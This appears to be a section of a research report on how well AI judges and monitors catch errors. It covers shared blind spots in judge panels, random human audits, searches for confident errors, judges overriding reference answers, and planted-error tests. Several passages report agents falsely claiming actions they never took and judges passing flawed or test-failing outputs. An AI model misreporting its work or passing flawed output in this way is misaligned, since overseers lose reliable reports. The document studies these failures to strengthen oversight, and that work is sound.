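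Even a varied panel can reach the wrong verdict when only one judge detects a flaw, because the others outvote it. On the assistant replies in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, at least one of Jev and the three language models matched the human label in 68.5% of cases. The best of the four matched it in 54.4%, and the middle rating of the three language models matched it in only 46.4%.

### What agreement and disagreement show

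A system can send any case where the judges disagree to human review, instead of letting the majority outvote the judge that objects. Kohli's data show how well this would work. The nine judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority choice of 100 people counted as correct.

| | Cases | Panel accuracy | Wrong panel verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
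| All nine judges agree | 319 | 90.9% | 29 |
| At least one disagrees | 681 | 63.1% | 251 |

Reviewing the cases where the judges disagreed would catch 251 of the panel's 280 errors, or 90%. Disagreement is therefore a useful signal, and it can appear in cases where a single judge would have been confident. But reviewers would have to read 68% of all cases, many of which were ambiguous for people too, and would still miss 29 unanimous errors. Kohli calculates that if the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, instead of 9.1%.

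Agreement between two judges is evidence that a verdict is right, but the evidence is weaker the more often they miss the same errors. Suppose 10% of outputs are flawed, and each of two judges accepts every sound output and misses 20% of the flawed ones. After the first judge accepts an output, the chance that it is flawed falls from 10% to 2.2%. If the second judge errs independently, its acceptance lowers the chance to 0.4%. If the second judge repeats 90% of the first judge's misses, its acceptance lowers the chance only to 2.0%.

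An average correlation can also hide the most important misses. Hossain and colleagues simulated a flaw that affects only some members of a panel. They selected cases where the judges most prone to favour an answer for its position in the prompt had supported the same side, then reversed the correct answers. Doing this to 20% of the cases lowered the correlation between the judges' votes from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority verdicts became less reliable. To find out whether a panel shares a blind spot, developers need labelled examples of that flaw.

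## Finding confident errors with information from outside the judge

When a judge represents flawed and sound outputs the same way, developers can expose its confident errors by giving it information that changes how it represents them, or by bringing in a person or program that detects the flaw. Adding AI judges helps only if one of them represents the flaw, and every other remedy has a similar limit.

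*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) shows that a model can give a wrong answer when it can't see that a document gives a familiar word a special meaning. One contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that is not in the exhibit. It answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause, but correctly when it also saw the definition.

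On 761 questions about an invented vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 70% of the time without the definition and 97% with it. When the model wrote its own definition from general knowledge, accuracy rose only to 71%, because this fixed 86 errors and caused 79 new ones. In 93 of the 229 cases where the model's first answer was wrong, ten further samples all repeated the mistake, so checking for disagreement between samples would not have revealed those errors.

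Outside information also improved a confidence score. Wu and Xiao tested Jev, one of the classifiers in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, with and without explanations of the terms drawn from the source. With the explanations, the AUROC of Jev's confidence rose from 0.64 to 0.82 on the invented vocabulary and from 0.64 to 0.87 on contracts. The explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, which may account for part of the rise.

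These models were answering questions rather than judging. The remedy was also weaker on real contracts, where the definitions fixed 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Developers also have to know that a definition is missing, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to that.

### Auditing accepted verdicts at random

Developers can measure how often a judge is confidently wrong, even if they don't know what it lacks, by having experts label a random sample of its high-confidence verdicts.

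Reviewing only the cases on which the judge abstains doesn't work. In population A, reviewers who read all 200 puzzling outputs would learn that the judge's provisional verdict was right on 120 of them. The other 800 verdicts could all be wrong or all be right, so the judge's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive limits of this kind. They recommend sorting outputs into bands by confidence and drawing a random sample from every band. The estimate is then

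accuracy = Σ (share of outputs in band j) · (accuracy in the sample from band j).

This works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the audit uses them only to sort the outputs. The researchers simulated such audits on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, where its true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 labels, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when every band received the same number of labels, and by 2.5 points when larger bands received more.

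They also asked whether human labels are better spent on direct audits or on measuring a judge's error rates to correct its pass rate. Let η be the number of labels a direct audit needs, divided by the number the corrected judge needs for the same precision. With θ for the true share of correct outputs and J for sensitivity + specificity − 1,

η = θ(1 − θ) · J² / [θ√(sens(1 − sens)) + (1 − θ)√(spec(1 − spec))]².

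The judge saves labels only if η is above 1. In the earlier example of a stronger model on harder problems, θ was 0.70, sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.17, so η is 0.043. Correcting this judge's pass rate would take about 23 times as many labels as auditing the outputs directly. Even with the old specificity of 0.68, η is 0.97, so the judge would save nothing. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, η exceeded 1 in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and evaluated model on MMLU-Pro. The formula also overstates the judge's value, because it assumes unlimited free verdicts and leaves out the effort of finding enough flawed outputs to label.

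The validity of a random audit doesn't depend on how good the judge is. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports simulations where all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. The audit's conclusions remained valid because the judges affected only how many human labels it needed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends random human audits as the default when the budget allows. Its method can give some outputs a higher chance of review than others, as long as every output's chance is known and above zero. For example, an error found in an output that had a one-in-ten chance of review counts as ten errors.

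### Comparing errors found with errors expected

An audit can also show whether a judge is overconfident. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, pointed out that any confidence below 100% implies some errors, so finding a few proves little. What matters is whether there are more than the confidence scores predict. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, measure this with the standardized discovery ratio:

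ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence),

where the sum covers all the cases in the audit. If experts audit 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, they should find about 5 errors. If they find 20, the ratio is 4.

A random 100 of the clean-looking outputs from population A would contain about 5 errors, for a ratio of 1, and a random 100 from population B would contain about 20, for a ratio of 4. The audit therefore reveals the problem in population B, where abstention had fallen and average confidence had risen. Chance does not plausibly explain a ratio of 4 in a sample this size, since even 10 or more errors would occur only about 3% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

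However, a population with a ratio of 1 can still contain confident errors. Population A has 35, exactly as many as its confidence scores predict. A developer who cannot tolerate a 5% error rate has to look at the error rate rather than the ratio.

An audit can find no errors even if the judge sometimes makes them. A judge with an error rate of 5% would get all of 59 random cases right 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). If 59 random verdicts contain no errors, developers can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. To conclude with the same confidence that it is below 1%, they need 299 random verdicts without an error.

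### Searching for unknown unknowns

A random audit measures the error rate but misses most of the errors. With 100 labels, it would find about 5 of the 35 errors in population A. Well before AI judges existed, researchers began looking for more efficient ways to find confident errors, which they called "unknown unknowns". Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) turned the search into a game, Beat the Machine, in which people earned money by submitting websites that fooled a hate-speech classifier. The more confident the classifier was in its mistake, the more they could earn.

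*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), introduced what they believed was the first algorithm for finding a model's confident errors. The algorithm groups cases with similar features and similar confidence, samples from each group, and asks an "oracle", normally a person, for the correct labels. It then samples most often from the groups where the oracle has found errors. In one test, they trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The algorithm sampled heavily from groups of white and brown dogs and largely avoided white cats, which were in the classifier's training data.

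Bennette and colleagues instead measured how much an input had to change before the classifier's answer flipped, then reviewed the inputs whose answers flipped more easily than the classifier's confidence suggested. On a set of speech sounds, this found about twice as many errors as the confidence scores predicted, while random search found roughly the predicted number. On a set of sentences where the classifier was hardly overconfident, the method found about as many errors as the scores predicted.

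These were small classifiers, and the searches depended on an assumption that may not hold for AI judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the errors must cluster, and the available features must distinguish the clusters, for any algorithm to do better than blind search. For the judge in population A, features such as the field of mathematics or the proof's author would have to come from outside its representation.

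Answer keys can also guide the search for errors. Wu and Xiao gave a small language model contract questions without the definitions and ranked the questions by how little probability it assigned to the correct answer. The top 23% of questions contained an estimated 66% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors. Because the ranking requires the correct answers, it can help build a test set but cannot flag errors in new outputs.

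A search through many possible patterns will also turn up some by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) check a pattern by randomly shuffling a property, such as whether a text is long, across the examples and measuring how large a difference in error rates arises by chance. In samples from two public benchmarks, a standard search tool found groups with high error rates, but none of the properties the researchers chose to test passed their check. The check is strict, and with these sample sizes it missed most real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points.

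### What the auditor has to see

Audits and searches work only if the auditor recognises the flaw. Park and colleagues' participants detected 39% of missing steps. If auditors detected errors in population B at the same rate, they would notice about 8 of the 20 in a sample of 100, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 1.6. If they shared the judge's blind spot completely, they would find none, and the judge would look underconfident.

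Careful reading may not be enough to find confident errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely used language model that runs on users' devices, found that the model's confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers. Comparing repeated answers revealed some of the errors, but would miss any error the model makes every time.

Auditors do much better when they have the correct answer. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), two annotators reviewed 500 randomly chosen confident errors by open-weight models and confirmed 493 (98.6%) as factual errors. The annotators had the official answers and all known alternative names, so the result shows that people can apply a reference consistently, but not that they would have found the errors without one.

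The reference can also be wrong, in which case a correct answer given with high confidence looks like overconfidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a scoring method that rejected "Hazell" because the reference answer was "James Hazell". Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by three points for one model and four for another. Auditors should check the label before they count a confident error.

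### When a reference contradicts the judge

Another option is to give the judge reference answers, which helped greatly in the *No Free Labels* experiments. A reference is most useful when the judge's own answer is wrong, but that is also when the judge is most likely to ignore the reference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges with four sets of factual questions. They replaced the correct reference with a false one that contradicted the judge's belief, then asked the judge whether an answer matched the false reference. Half of the answers did. The judge only had to compare two texts, so it needed no knowledge of the subject.

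On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o judged 98.5% of cases correctly with the original references. After the researchers replaced them with random answers of the same type, it judged 49.8% correctly, which is no better than guessing. Most of the errors came from rejecting answers that matched the false reference. With more plausible false references, GPT-4o still fell to 77.1%. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points on any set, so the problem is much smaller for at least one stronger model. Size alone did not solve it, though, since some larger Qwen judges did worse than smaller ones.

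The failure almost disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer. The judges could therefore follow the procedure, but tended to override references that conflicted with their own answers. A more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ only from 48.7 to 34.1 points, and asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points.

The experiment used false references to create conflicts, whereas developers normally supply true ones. A judge that rightly rejects an absurd reference might still accept a true one that corrects its mistake. When the answer is a number, a name or a choice from a list, it is safer for a program to compare it with the reference, because the judge then cannot override the reference.

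### Rules that check the record

A program can also check whether an agent followed required steps. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, compared a rule-based checker with AI judges on agents that retrieve test results and place orders in a simulated health-record system. She copied records of correctly completed tasks and inserted one error into each copy, producing 416 faulty records. Six open-weight judges assessed these faulty records, and the checker compared the agent's actions with the full patient record.

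| Inserted error | Cases | Found by the checker | Found by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required test result never retrieved | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but not taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
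| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the judges found 97% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 4% (0.29 × 0.13). They actually missed 3%, so their misses overlapped no more than chance would predict. Combining the six judges helped much less because their errors largely overlapped. The difference between the rates at which they flagged faulty and correct records rose from 0.81 for the best judge to about 0.85 for all six.

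The checker also misses some kinds of errors, such as wrong codes, for which it evidently had no effective rule. The experiment can't show how often the checker would reject good work, because Ghafouri used only records that had already passed it.

When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and flagged faulty ones no more often. Ghafouri explains this formally. If an error doesn't change what the judge sees, the judge will flag the faulty and correct versions equally often on average. This is the representation argument applied to a flaw that is missing from the input. Showing the judges the agent's actions, and then the system's responses, made most errors detectable.

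More information did not always help. When the judges also saw the agent's reasoning, they became worse at detecting values that contradicted the record. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judges acknowledged such a contradiction in their explanations but still passed the record. They already had the information in those cases, so more evidence would not have fixed the verdict.

### Planting errors

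Ghafouri's experiment and the test by Park and colleagues both depended on planted errors. Planted errors are useful because whoever inserts them already knows where they are. They can also reveal specific weaknesses in a judge before those weaknesses cause harm. For example, MedGemma, a judge trained for medicine, failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose model of the same size caught all nine.

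Planted errors only measure how well a judge detects the kinds of flaws that somebody thought to plant. Suppose a judge finds 87% of planted errors, but half of the real flaws are of a kind nobody planted, and it finds only 10% of those. Its real detection rate is 48.5%, and planting more errors of the same kinds would not reveal this.

Planted errors may also be easier to detect than a strong model's own mistakes. If someone changes one line of a correct proof, the rest of the proof may no longer fit that line. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' own mistakes often lack this mismatch. Ghafouri reduced the problem by changing the final answer to match an altered dose, but every faulty record still contained only one error.

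Her data include a small comparison with natural errors. The benchmark's own grader accepted 587 unaltered runs, and the checker flagged nine of them. In each of the nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never retrieved the test result that would justify that decision. None of the eight planted error types exactly matches this, because the planted version removed the retrieval before an order that the agent did place.

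Developers can make planted errors more realistic by using mistakes that experts have found in the evaluated model's own outputs, but these will not include mistakes the experts missed.

### Testing whether the judge can solve the task

Researchers can test the judge itself on problems with known answers. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used such problems to study a procedure in which the judge writes its own solution before seeing the output, then accepts the output only if the two match. In an earlier experiment by C. Zhou that Gozel cites, judges accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when they reasoned with the output in view, and 1.2% when they committed to an answer first.

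Gozel had Claude Sonnet 5 write solutions to four small programming tasks. A system repeatedly selected the solutions that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored highest. Hidden tests, which did not affect the scores, showed which solutions were correct. On two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct code from the start, so the judge had few errors to miss. For the other two, the table shows how many solutions out of 96 scored highly but failed the hidden tests in each of two runs.

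| Task | Usual judging | Judge commits first | Judge's own success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | 1 of 3 attempts |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | 0 of 3 attempts |

Having the judge commit to its own solution first eliminated the problem on the first task but made it worse on the second, where the judge's solution was wrong. In one run on the second task, the final solutions passed the same share of hidden tests as the judge's solution (0.667), yet the judge gave them an average score of 0.99. Lin and colleagues likewise found that weaker judges do worse when they use their own answers as references.

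The judge's success at a task predicted its reliability better than its price or general ability did. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, and under the usual form of judging it gave high scores to only 4 wrong solutions out of 96. The test cost about 3 pence for the smaller judge and 15 pence for the larger one.

The evidence is thin, though. The larger judge solved the interval task in one of three attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. Committing to a solution first worked there because the judge's solution was correct, but at that success rate it could easily have committed to a wrong one. All the judges came from one model family. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

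Committing to a solution before seeing the output can help a judge that knows the answer but would otherwise be swayed. It doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks. The outside information comes from the problems with known answers, which let developers check whether the judge's solution is worth using as a reference.

### Where the outside information has to come from

All of these methods need someone or something that is right where the judge is wrong. An auditor must recognise the flaw, a reference must contain the correct answer, and a person who plants errors must think of the kinds the evaluated model makes. Developers can give these jobs to a stronger AI model, but they must then find out which flaws that model misses, which takes another audit with another source of truth. They can stop auditing only when they reach a source at or above the evaluated model's level, or a task whose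 answers a program can check.

The source doesn't have to be better than the evaluated model at everything. An ordinary reader with the test log can catch a false report that a software test passed. An expert who couldn't have written a proof may still find its invalid step with more time, or with help from specialists in each part. But as models take on harder work, fewer people will be able to check it, and each label will cost more.

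Mechanical checks avoid the need for an expert on every case, but somebody has to decide what they check. The benchmark grader in the clinical study accepted all 38 records in which the agent never retrieved a required test result. Gozel found that the tests used to score the interval task contained no input on which the correct and faulty programs gave different results. Two of the thirteen hidden checks had the opposite problem, because they tested for something that wasn't in the task description. People can inspect and correct such checks more easily than a judge's representation. A proof assistant (a program that verifies formal proofs) could check every step of the forty-page proof once somebody had translated it into the assistant's language. A mathematician would still have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the author claimed to prove.
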